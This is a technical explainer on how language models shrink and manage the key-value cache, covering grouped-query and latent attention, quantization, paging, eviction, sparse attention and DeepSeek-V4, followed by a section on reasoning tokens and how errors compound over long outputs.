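Ainslie and colleagues' alternative, grouped-query attention, divides the heads into groups and gives each group one set of keys and values. It is the same as multi-query attention when there is only one group, and the same as ordinary multi-head attention when each head has its own group. To convert an existing model without training it from scratch, they averaged the key and value matrices within each group and then trained the model for another 5% of its original steps. The table shows results for the largest T5 model on summarization, translation and question answering.

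| Attention | Average score | Seconds per sample |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-head | 47.2 | 1.51 |
| Grouped-query, 8 groups | 47.1 | 0.28 |
| Multi-query | 46.6 | 0.24 |

With eight groups, the model kept nearly all the quality and most of the speed. However, the inputs had at most 2,048 tokens and the outputs at most 512, so the experiment is weak evidence about coherence over long passages. Ainslie and colleagues also acknowledge that their summarization score, which counts overlapping words, is flawed.

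Meta used eight key-value heads in Llama 2 70B partly because it ran its largest models on eight processors and divided the heads among them, according to *Llama 2* (2023). With a single key-value head, each processor would need its own copy, so the total cache would be as large as with eight. Meta also trained three 30-billion-parameter models to compare the designs. On HellaSwag, the multi-head model scored 75.1%, the grouped-query model 75.4% and the multi-query model 74.5%. On MMLU they scored 28.0%, 26.9% and 26.5%, but random guessing would give 25%, so that test hardly distinguishes them.

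Llama 2 70B has the same number of layers and the same vector length as LLaMA 65B, as *Is Bigger and Deeper Always Better?* (2023) confirms. Its cache is therefore exactly eight times smaller:

$$2\times80\times8\times128\times2=327{,}680$$

With a fixed number of key-value heads, the cache grows more slowly than the model. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives a cache size of 516,096 bytes per token for Llama 3.1 405B. That model has almost six times as many parameters as Llama 2 70B but needs only 1.6 times as much cache. Its token vectors are longer and it has more query heads, but neither affects the cache size. Both models have eight key-value heads of 128 numbers each, so only the larger model's additional layers increase the cache.

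### One latent vector for all heads

DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention in its V2 model and kept it in V3. In each layer, the model compresses a token's vector $h_t$ into a much shorter latent vector $c_t$. Each head $i$ has its own matrices for turning the latent vector into a key and a value:

$$c_t=W_{\text{down}}\,h_t,\qquad k_{t,i}=W^K_i c_t,\qquad v_{t,i}=W^V_i c_t$$

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 7,168 entries for $h_t$, 512 for $c_t$ and 128 heads. For each token, the cache holds the latent vector $c_t$ in place of 128 keys and 128 values. Unlike in multi-query attention, the heads can still have different keys and values, but these all come from the same 512 numbers. Training adjusts the compression along with the rest of the model, so those numbers come to hold whatever is most useful for prediction.

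Rebuilding every key and value for each new token would take a great deal of arithmetic. The model can avoid it, because multiplying the query by the transposed matrix gives the same score as multiplying the latent vector by the original matrix:

$$q\cdot(W^K_i c_j)=\big((W^K_i)^{\top}q\big)\cdot c_j$$

Suppose the latent vector is (2, 1) and a head's matrix turns $(x,y)$ into the key $(x,\ x+y,\ 2y)$. The key is (2, 3, 2), and a query of (1, 1, 0) gives a score of 5. The transposed matrix turns that query into (2, 1), whose dot product with the latent vector is also 5. The model transforms one query instead of thousands of keys. It handles values in a similar way, by averaging the latent vectors with the attention weights and expanding only the result:

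$$\sum_j a_j\,W^V_i c_j=W^V_i\sum_j a_j\,c_j$$

*LIMINAL* (2025) notes that software can merge these matrices with the ones that produce the queries and the layer's output.

Rotary positions complicate this. The rotation would come between the query and the key matrix, and it differs for every distance between two tokens, so no single transformed query would work for all distances. DeepSeek therefore leaves the keys from the latent vector unrotated and adds a separate rotated key of 64 numbers, which all heads share. The score is the sum of the two dot products. When DeepSeek extended V3's window from about 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, it applied YaRN only to this shared key.

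Each of V3's 61 layers stores 512 + 64 = 576 numbers, so the cache takes

$$61\times576\times2=70{,}272$$

bytes per token. Ordinary attention with the same 128 heads would take about 4 million, or 57 times as much. In exchange, each head compares 576 numbers per earlier token instead of 192. More arithmetic for less reading is a good trade in decode, where the arithmetic units are mostly idle.

The table compares the cache sizes. Generating each new token requires reading the cache once, and the last column shows how long that would take at 2 terabytes per second. The totals are for comparison only, since none of these models has a million-token window.

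| Model | Attention | Bytes per token | 1 million tokens | Time to read 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | Multi-head | 2,621,440 | 2.6 TB | 131 ms |
| Llama 2 70B | Grouped-query | 327,680 | 328 GB | 16 ms |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Latent | 70,272 | 70 GB | 3.5 ms |
| LLaMA 65B, if it used multi-query | Multi-query | 40,960 | 41 GB | 2 ms |

The effect of latent attention on quality is harder to judge. The DeepSeek-V3 report describes latent attention as performing comparably to multi-head attention, but bases this on earlier work with V2 and does not compare the two designs in V3. V3 was a strong model for its time, so any loss of quality can't have been severe.

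### Fewer bits per number

Quantization stores each number with fewer bits, usually 8, 4 or even 2 instead of 16. It can shrink the cache of a model that has already been through training, but it changes the numbers that the model attends to. The simplest method takes a group of numbers, divides the range from the smallest to the largest into equal steps, and rounds each number to the nearest step. With $B$ bits there are $2^B$ levels:

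$$s=\frac{\max x-\min x}{2^B-1},\qquad x'=\min x+s\cdot\mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{x-\min x}{s}\right)$$

One unusually large number can erase the differences between the other numbers in its group. With 2 bits, the group (0.1, 0.4, −0.2, 8) has the levels −0.2, 2.5, 5.3 and 8, so the three small numbers all become −0.2.

Keys contain many such outliers. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *KIVI*, found that the same few entries, or channels, hold very large numbers in every token's key. They therefore grouped the keys by channel, so that the large and small numbers have separate ranges.

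Values have no obvious outliers, but grouping them by channel for rounding severely reduces accuracy. A few tokens usually get most of the attention weight. Grouping by channel puts numbers from many tokens together, so an irrelevant token with a wide range can make the rounding of an important one coarser. Grouping by token keeps each token's error separate, so errors in unimportant tokens have little effect. Liu and colleagues tested the combinations with Llama 2 13B on CoQA, a set of questions asked in conversation.

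| Rounding | Score |
|---|---|
| None (16 bits) | 66.4 |
| 4 bits, keys and values by token | 66.5 |
| 2 bits, keys and values by token | 52.9 |
| 2 bits, keys and values by channel | 2.9 |
| 2 bits, keys by channel and values by token | 63.5 |

Their full method also keeps up to 128 of the most recent tokens at 16 bits, which they found crucial for hard tasks such as mathematics problems. The saving is smaller than "2 bits" suggests, because the cache must also store each group's minimum and step size. If these take 16 bits each, they add one bit per number in a group of 32.

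*TurboQuant* (Zandieh, Daliri and colleagues, 2025) spreads out the outliers before rounding by applying a random rotation to each vector, which turns a few large entries into many moderate ones. For example, rotating (8, 0) by 45° gives (5.7, 5.7). Rotating the query the same way leaves its dot product with the key unchanged. After a random rotation, the entries of any long vector follow nearly the same bell curve, so the software can use rounding levels computed in advance and store only the vector's length alongside the rounded numbers. Zandieh and colleagues proved that the squared error is at most about 2.7 times the smallest that any method could guarantee.

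They tested TurboQuant with Llama 3.1 8B on LongBench, a collection of tasks with long inputs. The average score was 50.06 with the full cache, 50.06 with 3.5 bits per number and 49.44 with 2.5 bits. Summarization suffered most at 2.5 bits, falling from 26.6 to 24.8. The fractions arise because some channels get an extra bit. (In the 2.5-bit version, 32 channels use 3 bits and 96 use 2, which actually averages 2.25. The stored lengths may account for the rest.)

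Later tests of TurboQuant were less favourable. In *A First Comprehensive Study of TurboQuant*, Kurtić, Goin and Marques compared it with 8-bit storage and concluded that 8 bits should remain the default. According to a daily.dev summary, 8-bit storage doubled the cache's capacity with negligible loss of accuracy, while the most compressed versions of TurboQuant scored up to 20 points lower on reasoning tasks. LongBench mostly requires short answers, but in a long chain of reasoning the model computes each token from rounded keys and values and then takes that token as input, so errors have more chances to build up. This probably explains part of the difference, and makes the reasoning results the better guide to long outputs.

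### Storing the cache in blocks

A server also has to fit the caches of many conversations into the same memory. Early serving software reserved one continuous block of memory for each request, often large enough for the maximum length, because the length of the reply was unknown in advance. For Llama 2 70B, with its 4,096-token window, a block of that size takes 1.3 gigabytes. A conversation that ends after 500 tokens uses 12% of it, and no other request can use the rest. Gaps between the blocks wasted more memory.

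In 2023, Woosuk Kwon and colleagues introduced PagedAttention together with the serving program vLLM. PagedAttention divides the cache into small blocks of, for example, 16 tokens, and assigns a new block only when the previous one is full. A conversation's blocks can lie anywhere in memory, and a table records their order. Operating systems have long managed ordinary memory in a similar way. With 16-token blocks, a 500-token conversation takes 32 blocks and leaves 12 places unused in the last one.

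Kwon and colleagues found that in earlier systems as little as 20.4% of the cache memory held actual keys and values. With PagedAttention, servers generated two to four times as much text in the same time. The model attends to the same keys and values as before, so its output does not change.

Requests can also share blocks. If a user asks for three versions of a reply, the server stores the prompt once and uses separate blocks only where the versions diverge.

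### Reusing the opening of a prompt

A chat service resends the whole conversation with each new message. Suppose a conversation has 50 turns and each adds 2,000 tokens of input. Leaving aside the replies, the model would have to prefill

$$\sum_{k=1}^{50}2{,}000\,k=2{,}550{,}000$$

tokens if it started from scratch each time. With prefix reuse, the server keeps the blocks from the previous turn and the model prefills only the new tokens, 100,000 in all.

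A model can reuse cached keys and values only up to the first token that differs. Above the lowest layer, a token's keys and values depend on all the tokens before it, so changing one word near the start invalidates nearly the whole cache, even if all the other tokens are identical. Putting the current time at the top of the standing instructions does this on every request. Editing an early message, listing the available tools in a different order, or deleting old messages to save space also invalidates the cache from the point of the change. Compaction, which replaces the history with a summary, forces a new prefill from where the summary begins. A model also can't simply reuse a document's cache when the document appears after a different opening. Developers therefore put fixed material first and add new material at the end.

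Reuse also fails when the server has already discarded the cache to make room. The chip maker AMD simulated 32 users, each with a 32,000-token opening, on its own processors. With an 8-bit cache, the openings didn't all fit in memory. The server found only 5.3% of the tokens it looked for in the cache, and it spent most of its time prefilling text it had already processed. With a 4-bit version of TurboQuant, the share of tokens found rose to 67.7% and total throughput rose by 63%. The smaller cache saved much more work here than its size alone would suggest, though the accuracy losses from rounding still apply.

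### Keeping caches in cheaper storage

People often take minutes or hours to reply in a conversation. The cache for 100,000 tokens takes up 33 gigabytes at Llama 2 70B's cache size per token and 7 gigabytes at DeepSeek-V3's, and the fastest memory is too expensive to hold that for an idle user. Servers can move the cache to ordinary memory or disks and load it again when the user returns, but this is worthwhile only if loading takes less time than a new prefill. At 5 gigabytes per second, the larger cache would take 6.6 seconds to load and the smaller one 1.4, so storing fewer bytes per token also makes loading faster.

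*PolarKV* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind that Alibaba Cloud sells to its customers. It keeps caches in a shared pool, so a conversation can continue on a different machine from the one that handled the previous message. Caches in frequent use stay in memory, and the others go to disk. Disks are not always cheaper than memory in a cloud, because providers often tie a disk's speed to its size, and a customer who needs the speed has to pay for unused space. Moving caches between machines also takes up scarce network capacity. PolarKV therefore pairs each portion of memory with a portion of storage on the same machine, so most transfers stay off the network. If a cache is missing or a machine fails, the model prefills the text again, which takes time but does not affect the answer.

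Zhang and colleagues report that PolarKV cut the wait for the first token of a reply by up to 80%. *Benchmarking tiered KV cache offloading on H100 GPUs in OpenShift AI 3.5* (Doddaiah, Perdomo and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gain for a Red Hat product. In those tests, the wait fell from 60 seconds to 10 and throughput rose 5.8-fold. Both companies were testing their own products. The benefit also depends on how often requests repeat earlier text, so a service that mostly receives new documents would gain little.

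## From 2020: keeping or reading only part of the past

Smaller entries slow the cache's growth but do not stop it. To save more, a model has to store or read less than one full entry per token.

Suppose a user mentions a penicillin allergy early in a conversation and asks about antibiotics 50,000 tokens later. The table shows how each approach could affect the answer.

| Approach | Size of the cache | What can happen to the allergy |
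|---|---|---|
| Keep and read every entry | Grows with every token | Attention may give it too little weight |
| Drop some entries | Can stay fixed | The model can no longer look it up |
| Merge entries | Grows slowly or stays fixed | It blends with other details |
| Keep every entry but read only a few | Grows with every token | The model misses it whenever the selection leaves it out, but may find it at the next token |

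Dropping an entry does not always remove all of its information from the cache. Tokens that attended to the allergy before it was dropped may carry some of that information in their own keys and values. However, the model computed those keys and values before anyone asked about antibiotics, so they may not contain the relevant part.

### Sliding windows

Longformer, a 2020 model for long documents, let most tokens attend only to a sliding window of nearby tokens. A few chosen tokens, such as those of a question, could attend to the whole text. In a language model, a window of $W$ tokens covers the current token and the $W-1$ before it, so the cache for that layer stops growing at $W$ entries and the work per token stays constant.

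Information can still travel further than one window, because each layer takes its input from the layer below. With a window of three tokens, token 9 attends to tokens 7, 8 and 9 in the lowest layer. One layer up, it attends to token 7 again, whose vector now includes information from tokens 5 and 6. Across $L$ layers with a window of $W$ tokens, information can travel $L(W-1)$ tokens, which is 7,747 tokens for 61 layers with windows of 128 tokens.

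This indirect route is less reliable than full attention, which compares the query from the antibiotics question directly with the key of the allergy. With stacked windows, the tokens in between have to pass the allergy forward before the question appears, much as a recurrent network does, and no information gets through from beyond the theoretical reach.

Many models therefore combine windows with some layers of full attention. In Gemma 3-4B, 29 of the 34 layers use windows. If each window held 1,000 tokens, a text of 100,000 tokens would need 5 × 100,000 + 29 × 1,000 = 529,000 entries across the layers instead of 3.4 million, or 84% fewer. The five full layers can still use details from anywhere in the text.

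### Attention sinks

If a model trained with full attention keeps only the most recent entries in its cache, its output turns to nonsense soon after the first few tokens leave the cache, even when those tokens are unimportant words. Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues explained why in 2023, when they introduced a method called StreamingLLM.

Because attention weights sum to 1, a head has to distribute all its weight even when no earlier token is relevant. Models learn to put the surplus on the first few tokens, called attention sinks, which every later token can attend to. Their value vectors tend to be small, so the weight on them adds little to the output.

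A formula in Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Monte Carlo Estimation for KV Cache Eviction*, shows what happens when a token disappears. If token $i$ has weight $a_i$ and value $v_i$, and the other weights grow to fill the gap, the output changes from $o$ to $o_{-i}$, where

$$o-o_{-i}=\frac{a_i}{1-a_i}\,(v_i-o)$$

Suppose a sink has 95% of the weight and a value of zero. The fraction is then 19, and $o_{-i}$ is 20 times $o$. The next layer receives a vector far outside its training range, and the error carries into later layers.

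StreamingLLM keeps the first four tokens along with a window of recent ones. It also counts positions within the cache instead of within the text, so distances between tokens never exceed those the model has learned to handle. Models stayed fluent across four million tokens. Replacing the first four tokens with line breaks worked almost as well, which suggests that the first tokens matter for their position and not their meaning.

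Some newer models do not need a real token for this purpose. In *DeepSeek-V4*, each head has a learned number $z$ that adds a term to the denominator of the softmax:

$$a_{tj}=\frac{\exp(s_{tj})}{\exp(z)+\sum_i\exp(s_{ti})}$$

Here $s_{tj}$ is the attention score. The weights can now sum to less than 1, or even to nearly 0, when no earlier text is relevant.

As with ALiBi, fluent output does not show that a model can recall earlier text, because the next word usually depends most on recent text. Bilal and colleagues compared cache methods on Mistral-7B with LongBench. In one task, the model had to identify the passage that matched a summary. It scored 87.0 with its full cache, 31.7 when StreamingLLM kept 128 entries, and only 18.2 with 512 entries, so a somewhat larger window did not help. On trivia questions, the score fell much less, from 86.2 to 74.2 with 128 entries, probably because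 the model had learned many of the answers in training.

### Eviction by past attention

Cache eviction can be more selective than keeping the newest tokens. H2O, a method from 2023, adds up the attention each token has received so far and keeps the tokens with the highest totals, along with some recent ones. SnapKV (2024) considers only the last $w$ tokens of the prompt. Its score for token $j$ is the average weight they give it:

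$$S_j=\frac{1}{w}\sum_{t=n-w+1}^{n}a_{tj}$$

where $n$ is the length of the prompt. This works well when the prompt ends with a question, because the question's own queries then help to pick out the relevant text.

The two rules can keep different words even in "The cat sat", the example from the first section. Suppose the cache has room for two entries and both methods keep the newest word, "sat". "The" has received weights of 1, 0.73 and 0.09, totaling 1.82, while "cat" has received 0.27 and 0.67, totaling 0.94. H2O therefore keeps "The" and drops "cat". SnapKV with $w=1$ counts only the weights from "sat", so it keeps "cat" instead.

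Neither rule can predict which earlier word will matter next. If the next word has the query (0, 2, 0, 2), its scores for the three words are 2, 0 and 0, so "The" should get 79% of the weight they share, but SnapKV has already deleted it. In a long conversation, the allergy can be deleted in the same way, because it may attract no attention for 200 messages before it becomes the most important fact in the text.

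In *IndexMem*, Yang, Gu and colleagues (2026) measured the damage on RULER, a set of synthetic tasks such as finding facts planted in a long text. The table shows scores for Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, on inputs of about 16,000 tokens.

| Entries kept | SnapKV | IndexMem |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 92.9 | 92.9 |
| 75% | 81.5 | 86.8 |
| 50% | 62.8 | 80.0 |
| 25% | 41.7 | 72.2 |
| 10% | 26.8 | 56.0 |

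IndexMem trains a small network to predict which tokens will get a high score from any query, not just the last few. It does much better than SnapKV but still loses over 20 points when it keeps a quarter of the entries. Training explains only part of its lead over SnapKV, since TOVA, an untrained method that also relies on attention weights, scored 68.7 with a quarter of the entries. On Llama 3.1 8B with a tenth of the entries, TOVA beat IndexMem 59.2 to 56.0.

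Bilal and colleagues tested more directly whether the problem is not knowing what the model will generate. Before evicting anything, their method has the model write four continuations of eight tokens each. It uses the queries from these continuations to estimate how much removing each prompt token would change the output. It then discards the continuations, shrinks the cache and starts the real answer.

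With 128 entries, Mistral-7B averaged 35.9 on LongBench when the method used only queries from the prompt. One trial continuation raised the average to 39.8 and four raised it to 40.3, compared with 42.5 for the full cache. Looking ahead briefly recovered most of the loss, which supports the view that past attention poorly predicts future needs. Processing took about 1.5 to 2.8 times as long as with a leading method that does not look ahead. Looking eight tokens ahead also does little to predict a question the user asks an hour later, when the evicted entries are already gone.

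Eviction does not always lower accuracy, since it can also remove distracting text. But it puts coherence at risk because the losses are permanent and hard to notice. The model has no record of what was evicted, and its output may be just as fluent after the allergy is lost.

### Merging entries into a fixed-size state

Merging is meant to keep some information from every token. IndexMem adds evicted keys and values to a fixed-size matrix that later queries can read. On LongBench, this helped most when the cache kept less than half of its entries, and it prevented some of the worst failures.

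Recurrent layers apply the same idea to the whole text and have no growing cache at all. In a simple version, each head keeps a state matrix $S$, updates it for each token and reads from it with the query:

$$S_t=\lambda S_{t-1}+k_t v_t^{\top},\qquad o_t=S_t^{\top}q_t$$

The factor $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, makes old information fade. If each key and value has 128 numbers, the state holds 16,384 numbers, as many as an ordinary cache stores for 64 tokens. The state stays that size even after a million tokens, and each new token takes as much computation as the first.

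The drawback is that stored facts interfere with each other. Suppose keys have two entries, values are single numbers, and nothing fades. Storing 5 under the key (1, 0) and 9 under (0, 1) gives the state (5, 9), and the query (1, 0) correctly returns 5. Storing 3 under the key (0.6, 0.8) then changes the state to (6.8, 11.4). The query (1, 0) now returns 6.8 instead of 5, and the query (0.6, 0.8) returns 13.2 instead of 3.

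Some newer designs correct for this by adding only the difference between the new value and what the state already returns for the new key. In the example, the state would return 10.2 before the update, so the layer would add −7.2 times the key. The query (0.6, 0.8) would then return exactly 3, but the update would damage the older fact, and the query (1, 0) would return 0.7 instead of 5. Longer keys allow more facts to be stored without overlap, but the number of keys that don't overlap at all can't exceed the number of entries in each key.

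Recurrent layers are therefore good at tracking general features of the text, such as its topic or style, but less good at recovering an exact name or number from far back. Full attention has the opposite strengths and weaknesses, so recent models mix the two. If one layer in four uses full attention, the cache is about a quarter of its usual size, and those layers can still look up exact details and pass them to the layers above.

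Two of the models Bilal and colleagues tested keep a growing cache in only a minority of their layers. Qwen3.5-9B uses recurrent layers for most of the rest, and Gemma-4-12B uses sliding windows. When the researchers cut the growing caches to 128 entries, the LongBench average fell from 53.0 to 48.6 for Qwen and from 27.3 to 20.9 for Gemma, even with their best method. The recurrent and sliding-window layers evidently did not make up for the entries removed from the growing caches.

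### Keeping everything and reading a little

Sparse attention avoids permanent loss by keeping the entries and choosing a few of them for each new token. *IceCache* (Mao, Ester and colleagues, 2026) keeps most of the cache in a server's ordinary memory instead of on the graphics processor. It groups entries with similar keys into blocks. For each new query, it searches for the blocks with the best matches and copies only those to the processor.

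Earlier systems of this kind stored blocks in the order of the text. The entries a query needed could be spread across many blocks, so the system had to load a lot of irrelevant text with them. Grouping similar keys together preserved 99% of the full cache's accuracy on LongBench with a budget of 256 tokens.

With a budget of 256 entries, eviction keeps the same entries for the whole answer, whereas IceCache can select a different 256 at the next token. The model can therefore still retrieve the allergy if it is irrelevant to one sentence but crucial to the next. However, IceCache does not reduce total memory, and Mao and colleagues acknowledge that moving data between the two kinds of memory adds delays that eviction avoids.

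### DeepSeek-V4

Eviction rules and IceCache work with models trained to read all of the past. The two DeepSeek-V4 models are trained to read selectively, and they combine this with merging and a sliding window. The larger model, V4-Pro, has 61 layers. After the first two, they alternate between light and heavy compression.

A lightly compressed layer works in four steps:

1. It merges the keys and values of every four tokens into one entry of 512 numbers. The entry is a weighted average over those four tokens and the four before them. The layer computes the weights from the tokens themselves, with separate weights for each of the 512 numbers, so it can keep different features from different tokens.
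2. A small component called the indexer gives every compressed entry a score for the current token.
3. The layer selects the 1,024 entries with the highest scores.
4. All 128 attention heads attend to these entries and to the last 128 tokens, which the layer keeps uncompressed. Each entry serves as both key and value.

The local window is necessary because a token can't attend to a merged entry that includes later tokens. Without the window, it couldn't attend to the earlier tokens in its own unfinished group of four. Recent words also tend to matter most for predicting the next one, which is another reason to keep them in full detail.

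The indexer has 64 small heads with short keys of its own. For token $t$ and compressed entry $s$, the score is

$$I_{ts}=\sum_{h=1}^{64}w_{th}\,\max(0,\ q_{th}\cdot k_s)$$

where the weights $w_{th}$ depend on the current token. Suppose there are only two heads, with weights of 1 and 0.5. An entry with dot products of 3 and −2 scores 3, because the negative match counts as zero. One with 1 and 6 scores 4, and one with −1 and 2 scores 1. If the layer could read two entries, it would take the first two. The indexer still has to score every entry, but it does so with short vectors and 4-bit numbers, which is much cheaper than full attention.

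A heavily compressed layer, which has no indexer, merges every 128 tokens into one entry and reads all the entries along with its own window of 128 tokens. These layers probably give the model a rough view of the whole text, while the lightly compressed layers supply details.

At a million tokens, where full attention would read a million entries, a lightly compressed layer holds 250,000 merged entries and reads 0.4% of them, while a heavily compressed layer holds about 7,800 and reads them all. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that, at this length, V4-Pro needs 10% of the cache and 27% of the computation per token that its predecessor, V3.2, needs. V3.2 already read only selected entries, but it stored one for every token. The V4 cache is about 50 times smaller than the cache for a common form of grouped-query attention.

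The models first train with full attention on sequences of about 4,000 tokens. They switch to sparse attention at 64,000 tokens, after a short stage that trains the indexer, and the sequences then grow to a million tokens. This lets the rest of the network adapt to using only part of the text.

The report includes two tests at a million tokens. In MRCR, the model must find one item among several similar ones in a long conversation, and in CorpusQA it must answer questions about a large collection of documents.

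| Model | MRCR | CorpusQA |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.9 | 71.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 83.5 | 62.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.3 | 53.8 |

V4-Pro's retrieval was stable up to about 128,000 tokens and became visibly worse beyond that. The comparison does not show how much of the gap to Claude comes from compression, because the models differ in many other ways.

V4-Pro scored lower without reasoning tokens, at 44.7 on MRCR and 35.6 on CorpusQA. The prompt is compressed the same way in both cases, so the compressed entries must have held much of the evidence that the model failed to use when it answered immediately. The model selects entries again for each reasoning token, which gives it more chances to find that evidence.

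### DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash

V4-Pro still has separate entries in every layer. DeepSeek (2026) removed most of this duplication in V4.1-Flash, a 40-layer model deployed in September 2026. Groups of layers share the same stored entries, but each layer has its own queries, so it can weight the entries differently. This extends the idea of multi-query attention from heads to layers.

The first two layers use only sliding windows. The next 18 form three groups of six, and each group stores one entry for every two tokens. The upper 20 layers all share one entry per token. That makes

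$$3\times\tfrac12+1=2.5$$

stored entries per token for the whole model. Each has 512 numbers at 4 bits, which take 256 bytes, and scaling factors that take another 32. The indexer's key adds 64 bytes plus 4 for its scaling factors. The total is

$$2.5\times(256+32+64+4)=890$$

bytes per token, or 890 megabytes for a million tokens. DeepSeek-V3 would need 70 gigabytes. The model practises with 4-bit entries in the last stage of training, so it can adapt to the rounding. Every layer also keeps its own window of 128 tokens, in 8 bits because these entries are more sensitive to rounding. The windows take a few megabytes in total, however long the text is.

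Layers share entries, and most also reuse an earlier layer's selection of which entries to read. Each layer reads at most 512 entries in addition to its window. Only four of the 40 layers score the whole text. One of these, the lowest of the upper 20 layers, also picks out a pool of up to 16,384 promising positions, from which four layers above it make new selections. As a result, the computation needed to generate a token rises by only a quarter when the context grows from about 4,000 tokens to a million.

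With the pool, the upper layers depend on one scan per token. If that scan misses the allergy, none of them can read it for that token, though the next token gets a new scan. The lower layers make their own selections and may still include it.

The upper layers' shared entries come from the output of layer 20, so prefill can stop halfway up the stack for most of the prompt, which nearly halves the computation. The sliding windows complicate this because each upper layer computes its window entries from its own input. When a server reuses a saved prompt, it may also have to rebuild the lower layers' windows.

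A model with 40 layers and 128-token windows would have to reprocess 5,120 tokens to rebuild every window exactly. DeepSeek reprocesses only the last 128 tokens and accepts approximate results, with a negligible loss of quality in its experiments. This suggests that stacked windows carry little information over long distances in practice, at least when the model has another way to access distant text.

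The next table lists the savings and the scores on LongBench-V2, a multiple-choice test about long documents where random guessing would score 25%. These scores are from the base models, before the final stages of training.

| Model | Cache at 1 million tokens, relative to V3.2 | LongBench-V2 |
|---|---|---|
| V3.2 | 100% | 40.2 |
| V4-Pro | 10% | 51.5 |
| V4-Flash | 7% | 44.7 |
| V4.1-Flash | about 2% | 45.2 |

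All three newer models beat V3.2 with a far smaller cache, and V4-Flash did so with less than half the parameters. Better training data probably explains some of this, so we can't conclude from the scores that compression is harmless. Among the base models, V4.1-Flash beat V4-Pro on both programming tests but scored six points lower on LongBench-V2. Its smaller cache could be one reason, but it also has about a third as many parameters and did worse on factual questions without long texts.

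DeepSeek also found that raising the context limit to a million tokens during training improved V4.1-Flash's results on very long programming tasks, so the model can evidently make some use of such lengths. The main results include no retrieval test at a million tokens, so it is unclear whether V4.1-Flash can find a single early detail as reliably as V4-Pro.

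## From 2022: more computation for each answer, and longer outputs

Reasoning tokens are tokens a model writes to work on a problem before it answers. They nearly doubled DeepSeek-V4-Pro's retrieval score at a million tokens.

### Why written steps help

A transformer passes every token through the same number of layers, whether the next word is "the" or the answer to a hard problem. Suppose a shop has 23 boxes of 48 pencils, sells 321 pencils and packs the rest into bags of nine. To give the number of bags immediately, a model has to multiply, subtract and divide in one pass through its layers. If it first writes that there were 1,104 pencils and that 783 remain, it then only has to divide 783 by 9 to get 87.

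Writing a result down also makes it easier to use. In each layer, attention reads keys and values that the model computed from the vectors entering that layer. If a model first computes the number 783 in layer 30, later tokens can read it only from layer 31 upwards, which leaves few layers to use it. Once the model has written "783", the number is part of the input to the first layer, so every layer can use it.

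### From prompting to training

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google introduced chain-of-thought prompting. They put eight worked examples in the prompt, and the model wrote out its own steps in the same format. On a set of school mathematics problems, this raised the accuracy of PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, from 18% to 57%. Small models did not benefit, because the steps they wrote were fluent but illogical.

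Wei and colleagues also tested whether the additional passes through the layers were enough on their own to improve accuracy. They had a model write a row of dots before its answer, about as long as the equation it would otherwise have written. Accuracy was no better than when the model answered immediately. This shows that the content of the steps mattered, but it doesn't rule out silent computation in general, because the model had never learned to use dots for anything.

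Later in 2022, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues found that the examples were unnecessary. Adding "Let's think step by step" raised the accuracy of a version of GPT-3 on the same problems from 10% to 41%.

OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, went further. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train it to reason at length. DeepSeek described a similar method in detail in January 2025, when it released its R1 model. For each problem, the model writes a group of attempts, and a program checks the final answers. If attempt $i$ earns a reward of $r_i$, its score is

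$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

Training makes the tokens in attempts with positive scores more probable and the tokens in attempts with negative scores less probable. If one of four attempts is correct, it scores 1.73 and the other three score −0.58 each. If all four are correct or all four are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

DeepSeek first applied this to a base model without giving it any worked examples of reasoning. The reward depended only on the final answer and the format, yet the responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The model also began to recheck its earlier steps. The worked examples in chain-of-thought prompts contained no mistakes, so they did not demonstrate how to recover from one.

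According to the research organization Epoch AI, several measures of AI capability began to improve faster around the time reasoning models appeared in 2024. It cautions that the speed-up may be smaller on tasks whose answers are hard to check, since reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer.

### Do errors have to compound?

More steps mean more chances to make a mistake. In 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that this dooms models that write one token after another. Suppose each step is correct with probability $p$, errors are independent, and the model never repairs one. The chance of getting through $t$ steps without an error is then $p^t$, and the length at which this chance falls to $s$ is

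$$H_s=\frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) used the same formula to argue for optimism. When $p$ is close to 1, $H_{0.5}$ is approximately $0.69/(1-p)$, so halving the error rate doubles the length. To go from 64 steps to 128, a model only has to improve from 98.9% to 99.5% accuracy per step, which would look like stagnation on a test of single steps.

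Models can also correct themselves. If a model catches and repairs a fraction $c$ of its errors, the formula becomes roughly

$$H_{0.5}\approx\frac{0.69}{(1-p)(1-c)}$$

If each step is 99% accurate, a model has an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error. Catching and correcting nine in ten errors raises that to about 690 steps, assuming that checking never introduces new errors.

The argument is weakest when the steps are single tokens. At 99.9% accuracy per token, a model would complete a 10,000-token chain without an error about once in 22,000 attempts. Reasoning models often reach correct answers after chains of that length, so fatal errors must be much rarer than one per 1,000 tokens, or the models must repair most of them. Many tokens also have several acceptable alternatives, and a clumsy word does not make a proof wrong.

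However, errors may also fail to be independent in a way that makes things worse, if one mistake makes the next more likely.

### Keeping a running total

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge, to measure how long a model can carry out instructions. The prompt contains a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model receives one or more of these words and must add their values to a running total. If "alarm" is worth 88 and "coach" is worth −31, the total after both is 57.

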